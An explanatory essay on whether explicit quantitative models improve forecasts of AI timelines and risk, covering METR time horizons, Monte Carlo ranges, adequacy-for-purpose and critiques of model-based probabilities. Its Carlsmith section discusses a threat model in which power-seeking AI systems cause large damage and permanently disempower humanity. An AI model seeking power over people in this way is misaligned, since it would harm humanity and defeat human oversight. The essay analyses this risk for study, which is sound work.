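# Do explicit quantitative models improve judgment about AI futures?

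## What an explicit model is and what "better judgment" could mean

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often concern unprecedented events, such as AI systems becoming able to do all the programming at an AI company. Some forecasters build an *explicit quantitative model*, a set of stated quantities and formulas that turns assumptions into a numerical conclusion others can recompute. Others weigh the evidence in their heads and estimate a date. People who fund AI safety work have to decide how much to rely on each kind of forecast, because a project that takes five years to produce results is worth little if the event it prepares for is three years away.

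Forecasters who agree that models are worth building still disagree about what to do with the output. Some treat it as the forecast, and think that if the assumptions are reasonable and the arithmetic is correct, one should believe the resulting date, however odd it feels. Others treat the model as a tool for thinking and weigh its output alongside expert opinion, historical comparison and intuition. The grantmaker Holden Karnofsky describes two similar habits of mind. *Sequence thinking* follows one chain of best guesses wherever it leads, while *cluster thinking* weighs several perspectives and limits the influence of the uncertain ones. A sceptic of both views may suspect that the numbers only make a guess look better than it is.

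### A toy model

Several recent models of AI progress rely on the *time horizon*, a measure introduced in 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines the 50% time horizon as the time humans take to complete software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. A horizon of ten hours means that the AI succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person ten hours, not that the AI works for ten hours. METR (2026) describes the growth of this horizon as a steady exponential, which makes it tempting to extrapolate.

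The following model does so with invented numbers. Suppose that AI now has a time horizon of 10 hours, and that a forecaster wants to know when the horizon will reach 2,000 hours, about one person's working year. If the horizon doubles at regular intervals, then

months to target = log₂(target ÷ current horizon) × doubling time.

Going from 10 to 2,000 hours is a 200-fold increase, or about 7.6 doublings. The target is about 31 months away if each doubling takes four months and about 54 months away if it takes seven. These doubling times resemble real estimates. The essay *METR Time Horizons* gives seven months as METR's older figure and puts the recent pace at about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months.

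The model has three input numbers, called *parameters*: the current horizon, the target and the doubling time. Forecasters can measure some parameters and must guess others. The *model structure* is the formula and the choice of what to include in it. The table shows how many months the toy model gives after various changes, each made to the original version.

| Change to the toy model | Months at a 4-month doubling time | Months at a 7-month doubling time |
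|---|---|---|
| No change | 31 | 54 |
| Current horizon 2.3 times shorter | 35 | 62 |
| Current horizon of 1 hour | 44 | 77 |
| Target of one working month (167 hours) | 16 | 28 |
| Target of 100 working years (200,000 hours) | 57 | 100 |
| Each doubling takes a tenth less time than the one before | 22 | 39 |

The current horizon is uncertain, even though it looks like the safest of the three parameters because METR measures it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the human completion times on which METR's figures depend. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size would move the toy model's date by only five to eight months, because 2.3 is little more than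 one doubling. Naam, however, argues from company data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of real research task that AI can complete, and that the discrepancy is growing. If ten benchmark hours corresponded to one hour of messy real work, the toy model would need eleven doublings, and if the discrepancy is growing, the doubling time is wrong as well.

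The target is mostly a guess, and it can affect the forecast more than anything else in the model. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), asks whether automating coding would take a horizon of one month at 80% reliability or a horizon of a hundred years. With those targets, the toy model gives forecasts from 16 to 100 months.

Changes in structure are harder to notice because they do not appear in a list of inputs. The toy model assumes that every doubling takes the same time, but in part of METR's range equal multiples are not equally hard. Fithian analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. A jump from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. The toy model starts above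 this range, so the finding does not refute its assumption, but the assumption is untested at 2,000 hours, far beyond the tasks in METR's suite. The AI Futures Project prefers a curve on which doublings get faster. It argues that AI systems will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, so the horizon must at some point become infinite. When Kokotajlo replaced that curve with a plain exponential and left his other parameters alone, his date for full automation of coding moved five years later, to 2034. Using the recent doubling time of about four months in the same exponential brought it back to 2030.

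### Ranges, and what lies outside them

A single doubling time hides the forecaster's uncertainty about it. *Monte Carlo simulation* means running a model many times with inputs drawn at random from stated ranges, to get a range of outputs. If the doubling time in the toy model is equally likely to take any value between four and seven months, a computer can draw a value, multiply it by 7.6 and repeat this thousands of times. A tenth of the runs reach the target within 33 months, half within 42 months and nine tenths within 51 months. Under these assumptions, the chance of reaching the target within three years is about 24%, which the forecaster could not work out from "31 months" or "54 months" alone.

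Simulation is more useful when several inputs are uncertain at once. If the target can also lie anywhere from 500 to 8,000 hours, with each doubling in that span equally likely, the range covering the middle 80% of runs widens from 33–51 months to about 30–55. It widens only modestly because a high target and a slow doubling time seldom coincide. It would widen more if the forecaster thought they tended to occur together, so the forecaster also has to assume something about how they are related.

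The simulation adds no information about AI. It converts stated uncertainty about the inputs into uncertainty about the output, and the input ranges here are as invented as the single values were. Every run also uses the same model structure, so no run includes a chip shortage that stalls progress. The true uncertainty is wider than the simulated spread, and we can't tell from the simulation how much wider.

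Forecasters who accept this usually adjust the model's output by hand for what the model leaves out, and the resulting forecast is called an *all-things-considered view*. Eli Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo on the AI Futures Model, moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. Kokotajlo intuitively expected earlier dates than the model gave, but he judged that his intuition was probably wrong, so he kept the model's median and widened the range on both sides.

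*Holistic judgment* means reaching a conclusion by weighing considerations mentally, without a formula. One example is *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), from the AI safety research group Redwood Research. It accepts that the events of 2025 give more reason to trust METR's trend, which raises the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by 2033, but judges that the absence of unusually fast progress that year outweighs this. A reader can follow each consideration but cannot recalculate how they were weighed. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) applies a deliberately simple formula to a closely related question and gives a median of late 2032. A reader who disagrees with an input can change it and recalculate the median. The two approaches overlap, since METR used judgment to choose its formula and the Redwood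 piece uses numbers throughout.

### Three meanings of "improve"

The AI Futures Project gives several reasons for modelling. Its best guess is that forecasts from quantitative trends have a better historical record than intuition alone. It expects people who build models to be less unprepared for what happens. It also values modelling as a way to weigh considerations openly, rather than "implicitly and all in our head". These claims concern the accuracy of forecasts, the results of decisions and the clarity of reasoning, and any one of them could be true while the other two are false.

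Accuracy is the easiest sense of "better judgment" to define. A forecaster has good *calibration* if her stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 70% of the events she gives a 70% chance do occur. Calibration alone is a weak test, because a forecaster can pass it by giving every event the average rate at which such events happen. The *Brier score* is stricter. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. Suppose seven of ten events happen. Anna says 70% every time, while Ben says 90% for the seven that happen and 10% for the three that do not. Anna is better calibrated, but Ben has the better Brier score, 0.01 to her 0.21.

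- Anna: 0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21
- Ben: 0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01

Anna is perfectly calibrated and Ben is not, because all the events he gave a 90% chance happened, but Ben's forecasts are far more useful. Anna scored only slightly better than the 0.25 that someone who knows nothing would get by saying 50% to everything.

More accurate forecasts need not lead to better decisions. A funder using the toy model might be able to pay for either a two-year or a four-year research programme. The two-year programme finishes before the target is reached at either doubling time, so a more precise forecast within the range of 31 to 54 months would not change the decision to fund it. The four-year programme finishes 17 months too late at the faster pace and about six months early at the slower one, so a better estimate of the doubling time is worth a great deal of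 effort for that grant.

Clear reasoning that others can check is a different kind of benefit. METR publishes its code and raw data with *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and outsiders have reworked the figures. ErnestScribbler's analysis also shows the limits of such checking. The doubling time could be off if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, and he has had to ask METR for the data needed to test this. Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) face an extreme version of the same problem. METR had unusual access to the company and could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The conclusions may well be right, but readers have to take them largely on trust. Anyone can check every step of the toy model, but its numbers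 are made up.

### Strong and weak effectiveness

A parallel debate about *decision analysis* has produced two useful terms. Decision analysis is a formal procedure that lists options, assigns probabilities and values to outcomes, and computes which option is best. *Improving and Measuring the Effectiveness of Decision Analysis* (2008), a chapter by Robert Clemen, a decision analyst at Duke University, calls a method *strongly effective* if it tends to produce consequences that achieve the decision maker's objectives. A method is *weakly effective* if, at the time of choosing, informed judges generally prefer the choices it produces.

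Clemen saw no compelling reason why one kind of effectiveness should imply the other. A technique might convince a decision maker that the recommended option is the best available even though it will turn out worse than the alternatives. Sceptics about models of AI futures worry that a careful simulation could likewise persuade every informed reader that a plan is good and still be wrong about the world.

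Douglas Hubbard and Douglas Samuelson, in INFORMS's *Analysis Placebos* (2009), use "weakly effective" for methods whose users are satisfied or prefer the results. That is a lower standard than Clemen's, since users can like a process whose choices an independent panel would reject. Hubbard and Samuelson compare such a process to brandy, which makes a freezing climber feel warmer while he loses heat faster. Satisfaction is also easy to measure, so studies of a method may measure nothing else.

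Evidence of strong effectiveness is much harder to get, because a good decision can turn out badly by chance. Betting at even odds that a die will not show a six is right, but the bet loses one time in six. Hubbard and Samuelson conclude that a test must follow many decisions over a long period and compare them with the decisions of people who used another method, as a drug trial compares patients with a control group. Clemen proposed trials in which patients with the same illness would choose their treatment by different methods and researchers would then follow their health. In 2008 he knew of "virtually no research" that had compared decision analysis with other techniques for strong effectiveness (his chapter is in *Decision Modeling and Behavior in Complex and Uncertain Environments*, edited by Kugler, Smith and colleagues).

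Such tests are poorly suited to questions about AI futures, because many of the important ones have not resolved and each will resolve only once. If the toy model gives a 24% chance of reaching the target within three years, its Brier score will be 0.58 if AI reaches the target and 0.06 if it does not, where lower is better. Neither result shows whether 24% was the right number. By the usual statistical standards, it takes roughly forty resolved questions to distinguish a forecaster whose 70% events happen 70% of the time from one whose 70% events happen half the time, and those questions should not all depend on the same underlying trend.

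The large questions don't allow repeated trials, even in principle. Clemen gives the example of an expert who must estimate the probability that a newly redesigned system in a nuclear reactor will fail, but who has no class of similar systems in which to count failures. He also observes that a person can follow only one path through a decision tree, so nobody sees what would have happened under the rejected option. A funder who acted on a short timeline will not learn what a longer one would have led her to do, or how that would have turned out.

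Forecasters can still score themselves on short-range questions, such as the time horizon of next year's best system, and some of these resolve quickly. But these questions depend on measuring capabilities, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the capabilities most relevant to automating AI research are also getting harder to measure. Much of the best evidence on whether formulas help judgment therefore comes from fields with many similar cases and quick feedback, and it applies to AI only as far as AI forecasting shares those conditions.

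## What models are for besides prediction

Nobody can check a forecast's accuracy before the event happens, and for many AI forecasts that will take years. Modelers in other fields have long faced the same problem, and many of them say that prediction is only one of a model's uses.

*Why Model?* (Epstein, 2008) lists sixteen reasons to build a model other than prediction, including explaining something, guiding data collection, bracketing outcomes within plausible ranges and disciplining a policy debate. Epstein, who builds simulations of societies and epidemics, thinks a model can often explain something without predicting it. Plate tectonics explains earthquakes, but seismologists cannot use it to predict when and where the next one will strike. He also argues that everyone uses models. A person who imagines how an epidemic would spread is already using one, with assumptions that nobody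 has written down or checked, so the only choice is whether to make the model explicit. Some AI forecasters defend their numbers with the same argument.

An explicit model allows *sensitivity analysis*, which means varying each input to see how much the output changes. In the toy model of the previous section, the date depended far more on the target horizon than on the current horizon. A funder who believed none of the dates could still conclude that studying what horizon would automate a job is worth more than measuring today's horizon more precisely. Epstein's case is plausible, but he argues as a practitioner and does not compare people who write their models down with people who don't.

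### Why modellers simplify

Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, argued that biologists have to simplify their models. A faithful model of an ecosystem would need perhaps a hundred simultaneous equations and hundreds of parameters, some of which would each take a lifetime to measure. Computers could not solve the equations, and even a solution would mean nothing to a human reader. Levins also argued that biologists cannot maximize generality, realism and precision all at once.

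Many fishery biologists gave up generality. They measured the few quantities that matter to one population in the short term and got precise predictions for that population only. Physicists who moved into biology tended to give up realism, writing general equations that left out time lags and hoping that the errors would cancel. Levins preferred to give up precision. He assumed only that one quantity rises or falls with another, and his conclusions were comparisons, for example between tropical and temperate species. The toy model gives up realism. Its formula is general enough to fit anything that doubles at regular intervals, and its answer is precise to the nearest month. A model of the kind Levins preferred might show that the target arrives sooner if AI speeds up AI research, without giving a date.

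A simplified model may produce a result only because of how it simplifies. Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models that simplify in different ways. If they agree, the result probably doesn't depend on any one model's details, or as he put it, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." For example, three of his models agreed that species in uncertain environments evolve to use a broader range of conditions.

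He also gave an example of a result that does not survive. A standard equation for the growth of a population of size x is

growth = r × x × (K − x) ÷ K,

where r is the growth rate of a small population and K is the largest population the environment can support. From this equation one can derive that fast-growing species have smaller average populations. Levins pointed out that the result can reverse if predators remove a constant share p of the population. The population then settles at K × (1 − p ÷ r). With K at 1,000 and p at 0.1, that is 500 animals if r is 0.2 and 800 if r is 0.5, so the faster-growing species now has the larger population. Levins concluded that nobody could assert the original result as a biological fact.

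Dates from AI timeline models can be fragile in the same way. Kokotajlo found that changing the curve moved his forecast by five years. Agreement between models is reassuring only if their assumptions differ. Two forecasts that both extrapolate METR's time horizon share their data and much of their structure, so they are not independent.

### Adequacy for purpose

If every model is partly false, observations cannot show that a model is true, and a user who thinks one success has confirmed a model may trust its other results without reason. In *Model Evaluation*, the philosopher Wendy Parker (2020) proposes that evaluators instead ask whether a model is *adequate for a purpose*. This builds on an older view of models as tools, which she associates with works including Margaret Morrison and Mary Morgan's 1999 essay on models as "mediating instruments". She also cites the philosopher William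 Wimsatt for the idea that deliberate misrepresentation can be useful. For example, a modeller may knowingly leave out a real process to learn how much it contributes.

Parker defines adequacy in two ways. A model is adequate in a single case if using it achieves the purpose, which can happen by luck. It is adequate for a type of use if using it in that way would very likely achieve the purpose. This second kind of adequacy depends on the target, purpose, user, method and circumstances together. Her example is a model of storm surge, the local rise in sea level near a hurricane. Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center follow a set procedure and use the model to predict whether the water at particular places on the US coast will exceed hazardous levels within 48 hours. The circumstances include working computers and a climate like today's. A change in any of these factors could make the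 same model inadequate.

The economist Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation, published around 1970, is small enough to assess in full. People from two groups live on a grid, and each person wants at least, say, 30% of their neighbours to belong to their own group. Anyone below that share moves to a free square. If the two groups alternate like the colours of a chessboard, at least a third of each person's neighbours (counting diagonals) are from their own group, so nobody wants to move. After a few people leave at random, some of those remaining fall below 30% and move, which pushes others below it. The grid usually ends up far more segregated than anyone demanded.

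Schelling's model is adequate for finding out whether mild preferences *could* produce sharp segregation. Someone who sees a segregated city and infers that its residents must be strongly prejudiced can run the model's rule with various thresholds and starting patterns, and a few runs are enough to show that something is possible. The model leaves out rents, incomes and discriminating landlords, which helps here because they can't be causing the segregation in the runs. The same omissions are serious if the purpose is to explain why Chicago is segregated, because strong prejudice could have produced the same pattern. The model is useless for forecasting Chicago's neighbourhoods in ten years, since it has no streets and nothing that links a round of moves to a year.

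A model's usefulness depends as much on who uses it as on what it represents. Parker gives the example of a model whose equations are very accurate but too complex for its users to pick out the explanation they need. A simulation of AI progress might likewise be useful to its programmers, who know which inputs drive the result, but not to a funder who sees only a median date.

Climate scientists already judge the same model adequate for some purposes and not for others. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how they gave less weight to some climate models, or excluded them, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables. Such judgments are harder when different people produce and use a result. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues from a case in microbiome research that this separation can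 stop adequacy for purpose from being a good standard for data. METR's time horizons seem to be in a similar position, because outsiders use the published figures in forecasts that METR doesn't control.

### The case against

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argue that nobody can verify a numerical model of a natural system. Natural systems are never closed, so something outside the model can always affect the result, and different models can produce the same output. Agreement with observation therefore gives a model only partial support. Concluding from this agreement that the model is true commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent, like concluding that it rained because the street is wet.

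AI progress is at least as open a system as an aquifer, since wars, laws and chip shortages can all affect it. The toy model also illustrates non-uniqueness. If every doubling takes 4 months, two doublings take 8 months. If each doubling takes a tenth less time than the one before, they take 7.6 months. Today's measurements can't detect a difference that small, so both versions would pass a check after two doublings. But their predicted dates for reaching the 2,000-hour target are more than 8 months apart.

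Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, noted that some modellers consider validation essential and others consider it impossible. Oreskes and colleagues think models are valuable primarily as heuristics, meaning that they help people think, so their argument doesn't undermine Epstein's sixteen reasons for modelling. It is a much stronger objection to treating a date forecast by a model as knowledge. Parker shares their worry about overconfidence but thinks evidence can support using a predictive model for a particular kind of purpose.

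In *Escape from model-land*, Thompson and Smith (2019) worry about people who confuse a model with the world. They define *model-land* as a hypothetical world in which the model's assumptions hold perfectly and its frequencies count as probabilities. The toy model's 24% chance of reaching its target within three years applies in model-land. It becomes a probability about the real world only if somebody judges that the assumptions hold well enough. Thompson and Smith also warn of "Big Surprises", important events that a model cannot represent. When one happens, they think the forecaster should discard the model's probabilities rather than just update them.

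They distinguish two kinds of forecasting task. In "weather-like" tasks, such as forecasting an exchange rate, one system makes hundreds of forecasts and people can see when it fails. In "climate-like" tasks, there may be only one forecast. For example, physicists had no earlier cases to draw on when they calculated whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Forecasting when AI will fully automate AI research is also climate-like.

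More computing power does not solve the problem. Weather forecasters handle uncertain starting conditions by running a model from many slightly different starting points. But if the equations are slightly wrong, a forecast can go badly wrong even from a perfect start, which Thompson and Smith call the *hawkmoth effect*. It is also unclear how anyone could assign probabilities to all the equations a modeller might have written. The hawkmoth effect concerns chaotic systems. Simple trend models of AI are not chaotic, but errors from wrong equations still grow in them, as the two doubling patterns show.

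Thompson and Smith use models themselves. One of them helped a network of aid organizations anticipate a heatwave in Pakistan in 2018, because a reasonably confident forecast was possible several days ahead, in time for the network to act. When a forecast has no useful information, they advise deciding on other grounds. They call it nonsense to use a misleading forecast just because it is the best available.

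In 2013 the economist Robert Pindyck made a harsher complaint about the models that combine climate and economics to estimate the cost of carbon emissions. He argued that modellers choose some crucial inputs arbitrarily, that their assumptions about the damage from warming have no theoretical or empirical basis, and that the models provide no information about catastrophe, which matters most. He concluded that such models are close to useless for policy and create an illusion of knowledge and precision. His complaint also challenges Epstein, because a model that makes one debate more disciplined may mislead people in another.

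### What would count as failure

It is fair to call Schelling's model only a tool for thinking, but a modeller whose forecast has failed can make the same claim as an excuse. *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a book about a computer model of world population, industry and resources, shows how hard it can be to tell the two cases apart. It cautioned that its graphs were not exact predictions, but also claimed that the model was already of some use to decision-makers. Many readers took the book as a forecast and criticized it as one. Its defenders could reply that the model was only an illustration, but a decision-maker could hardly use it without believing something about the actual future.

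Parker advises evaluators who cannot tell whether a model is adequate for one purpose to consider an easier one, such as showing what is possible instead of what will happen. This is sensible if they gather evidence that the model serves the easier purpose. If they switch only after a forecast fails, and look for no new evidence, no failed forecast can count against the model. Moving from an easier purpose to a harder one also requires new evidence, as banks' use of risk models before the 2008 crisis showed.

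**Prediction.** A predictive model fails if forecasts published before the events are less accurate than a simple rule, such as extending last year's trend. A good fit to past data is weak evidence for the model, because the modeller could have adjusted it until it fitted. Parker notes that direct tests are sometimes impossible or undesirable. Rather than wait for a reactor breach to test a model of how radioactive material spreads, scientists test it on other materials in other places, and must then allow for differences such as simpler terrain. Next year's time horizon is a similarly indirect test of a model that forecasts the automation of AI research. A bad miss would be strong evidence against the model, but a success would be only weak evidence for it, since the result would be consistent with both constant and accelerating doublings.

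People also use models to explain why something happens. An explanatory model fails if the mechanism it proposes is missing from the case it is meant to explain, or if the same pattern appears without that mechanism. For example, a model might attribute faster AI progress to AI systems doing AI research. If progress sped up before such systems did much research, the explanation is wrong, even if every date the model predicted is right.

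**Exploration.** Levins thought that models should be judged by whether they generate good testable hypotheses, so an exploratory model fails if it suggests nothing worth testing. It also fails if its lessons don't hold under a different simplification. In the toy model, the target seemed to matter more than the doubling time. Targets from one working month to 100 working years spread the date over 41 months at a four-month doubling time, while plausible doubling times spread it over only 23. But if each doubling takes a tenth less time than the one before, both spreads shrink to about 17 months. The current horizon still matters least of the three, but the model no longer gives a reason to study the target before the doubling time.

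**Communication.** Evidence that a model communicates well has to come from its readers. The model fails if they come away believing something its builders did not claim, for example if they remember the median date and forget the range. Researchers could test this by giving some readers the model and others a prose account of the same reasoning, then asking both groups what the work claims and how sure its builders are. Asking readers whether they found the model helpful would show weak effectiveness at most.

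A model of AI futures often has several of these purposes, and one result may not bear on all of them. If the AI Futures Project's dates turn out to be wrong, that would count against its hope that quantitative trends forecast better than intuition, but it would be little evidence about the project's other claim, that people who build models are less unprepared for what happens. Testing that claim would require comparing model builders with similar people who had thought about the same events without building a model.

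## The argument that numbers expose hidden assumptions

One defence of explicit models is that they show people where they disagree. A claim such as "AI could well be catastrophic this century" rests on several others, about technology, business and politics, and two people can argue about it without noticing which of these they disagree about. A modeller has to write each one down and give it a number. Readers can then find the number they reject, replace it and see how much the answer changes. If this works, a dispute about whether to worry narrows to one or two inputs.

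Each of these steps can fail. The modeller may leave out a premise, her numbers may be as arbitrary as the words they replace, and people who find the premise they disagree about may still not agree on it.

The AI Futures Project relies on this defence. It admits that only some of its model's parameters rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses, but it publishes an interactive version in which readers can substitute their own. It also found that building models helped it see which arguments deserved the most attention. Between April and December 2025, its median date for the full automation of coding moved three to five years later. It attributes more of this shift to better modelling, mainly of how AI speeds up AI research, than to new evidence. Defenders can rightly say that the team found and corrected the weak part of its model because the model was explicit. Sceptics can also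 rightly say that the date published in April depended heavily on how the team had chosen to build the model.

Eli Lifland defended the April version in an online exchange. He argued that forecasting advanced AI is important, that nobody can include all the relevant factors without guessing some parameters, and that publishing a model makes the forecaster's reasoning clearer than a vague justification without one. He noted that intelligence analysts and prediction markets also use intuitive estimates. His critic replied that readers cannot reproduce an intuition, so they cannot see why a parameter has its value. The critic also complained that two assumptions about accelerating progress almost entirely determined the date, and that they belonged at the front instead of in an appendix. Lifland agreed that more tests of how the assumptions affect the date would have been ideal, but doubted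 that they would have changed the overall conclusion. The complaint about the appendix is serious, because a reader who can change every input still learns little without knowing which inputs matter.

### Carlsmith's six premises

A short model makes it easier to see which inputs matter. Joseph Carlsmith wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization. The report estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilization. It considered what it called APS ("advanced, planning, strategically aware") systems, which outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or political strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people.

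Carlsmith gave each of six premises a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true. Multiplying these gives the probability that all six hold. The last column shows what the result would be if a reader were certain of the premise in that row and accepted his other numbers.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far | Result if this premise were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: people can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
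| Incentives: there are strong reasons to build them | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
| Alignment difficulty: systems that avoid unintended power-seeking are much harder to build than attractive ones that do not | 40% | 20.8% | 12.8% |
| Damage: some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of harm | 65% | 13.5% | 7.9% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
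| Catastrophe: that loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

Carlsmith explained each number. On alignment difficulty, he expected developers to struggle to control the objectives of systems trained by machine learning. But he thought it might not be so hard to make a system behave well in the situations it would meet, and he expected companies to have reasons not to deploy doubtful systems. He gave disempowerment only a 40% chance because $1 trillion is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, and a world that had suffered that much damage might still bring AI systems under control.

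The table shows some consequences of Carlsmith's estimates that readers would probably miss in prose. Changing only one of his six numbers cannot raise the total above 13%. A reader who puts the risk at 25% must therefore disagree with at least two of them, for instance by raising both alignment difficulty and disempowerment to 90%, which gives 26%. A sceptic can reduce the total to 0.5% by lowering alignment difficulty to 4%, even if she accepts his other five numbers.

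Other researchers have used the premises of Carlsmith's model as well as its overall estimate. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) examines evidence on claims that closely match those premises, including whether capable systems with the wrong goals will seek power. This fits the exposure argument, since researchers can look for evidence of power-seeking much more directly than they can for an overall estimate of 5%.

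Carlsmith added a note in May 2022 that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he gave no new probabilities for the premises and no reasons for the change. Raising the probability of the alignment difficulty premise from 40% to 80% would double the total, as would raising each of the first five premises by about a seventh of its value. A funder would want to know which premises changed, because more pessimism about alignment and shorter timelines call for different grants. The model shows the assumptions behind his original estimate but not those behind the revised one.

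### The multiple-stage fallacy

Carlsmith discusses an objection to his own method, the *multiple-stage fallacy*, which he credits to the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The fallacy is splitting a claim into so many steps that the product of their probabilities comes out too low.

One reason multi-stage estimates can be too low is that people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. Someone who never goes above 90% will give a ten-stage argument at most about 35% and a twenty-stage argument at most about 12%, even if every stage is nearly certain. Another reason is that people estimate later premises without imagining that the earlier ones have come true. In a world where AI has caused $1 trillion of damage, companies have deployed dangerous systems and society has failed to respond to early warnings. Someone who pictures today's more reassuring world when estimating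 the chance of disempowerment will give too low a number.

The conclusion can also come true by a route not on the list. For example, developers might deploy a dangerous system by accident, even if nobody wanted to deploy it. Carlsmith accepted that this made his estimate a lower bound and thought he should perhaps raise it by a percentage point or two.

To check for these biases, he compressed the argument into three premises with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. He also restated the argument to estimate the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and got about 95%. He doubted that these checks helped much, because he was used to thinking in six premises and had tried to keep his numbers consistent. The agreement therefore isn't independent evidence for 5%. His better reply is that an argument with few stages can have the opposite fault, since a single premise may implicitly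 require several things to all happen.

The fallacy is a stronger reason to distrust the product of Carlsmith's probabilities than to distrust his list of six premises. Readers can use the premises to find where they disagree with him, even if all his probabilities are too low.

A modeller can also adjust guessed inputs until they produce the answer she wants. Raising each of Carlsmith's probabilities by ten percentage points (capping the last at 100%) gives 12.7%, while lowering each by ten points gives 1.6%. Few readers would call any one of these changes unreasonable, yet together they produce an eightfold difference. The modeller may do this without dishonesty, by stopping her revisions when the answer feels right. Carlsmith's own tests with low and high inputs gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his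 mood. Publishing the inputs lets critics show how much the answer depends on them, but not which inputs are correct.

How guesses are averaged can matter as much as the guesses. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates used conditional probabilities that varied by several orders of magnitude and calculated a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI. In the *Dissolving AI Risk* discussion, commenters disputed the use of the *geometric mean*, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. If one expert says 0.1% and another says 10%, the geometric mean is 1% and the ordinary average is about 5%. One commenter thought there were fairly sound reasons to use a geometric mean by default (of odds rather than probabilities), but also a reasonable argument for simple averages. As the exposure argument predicts, the dispute had narrowed to one visible choice, but commenters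 still disagreed about which average to use.

### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to use past cases, as a car insurer does, but no past events are similar enough to human extinction by AI. The second is to calculate from a theory. Astronomers combine theory with records of small asteroid impacts to estimate the risk from large ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of technology and governance. The third is to use her own judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers".

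Supporters of this argument point to a 2022 tournament run by the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute. A quarter of its AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more. A quarter of its *superforecasters*, people with excellent records on shorter-range questions, put it at least a hundred times lower.

A good track record would not show whom to believe about rare risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and a second who also knows them but never gives a probability below 1%, and so greatly exaggerates rare risks. It would still take about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of the first scoring better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score. They also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to take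 up AI safety or forecasting.

They object to using these numbers in public policy, where a government must be able to justify burdensome restrictions to the people they affect. They do not object to academic forecasting, and they think forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. Their objection also does not refute the exposure argument, which requires people to compare their numbers but does not require the numbers to be accurate. A policymaker can avoid the mistake they describe by using Carlsmith's premises to decide what to ask experts, rather than treating his 5% as a measurement.

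In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Molly Hickman (2024) replies that probabilities for rare or unique events can be useful for policy. Hickman worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus and had helped run the Forecasting Research Institute's study described below. She also argues that probabilities complement scenario planning and make forecasters accountable, since others can track who predicts AI progress well. The accountability argument is good for forecasts that resolve in a few years, but it does not answer the point about rare events, where even a long record can't distinguish a careful forecaster from an alarmist.

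Aryeh Englander, a reader commenting on AI Snake Oil, argued that if the forecasts are unreliable, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident that restrictive policies are unnecessary or would increase the risk. He concluded only that ignorance supports neither side, not that governments should restrict AI.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology accepts much of the criticism but recommends more numbers. He argues that a single probability mixes up randomness with ignorance. In his example, you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. If you assume that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. Without that assumption, you know only that it is between 1/6, which Lohn calls the *Belief*, and 4/6, which he calls the *Plausibility*. He uses the gap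 between them to measure ignorance.

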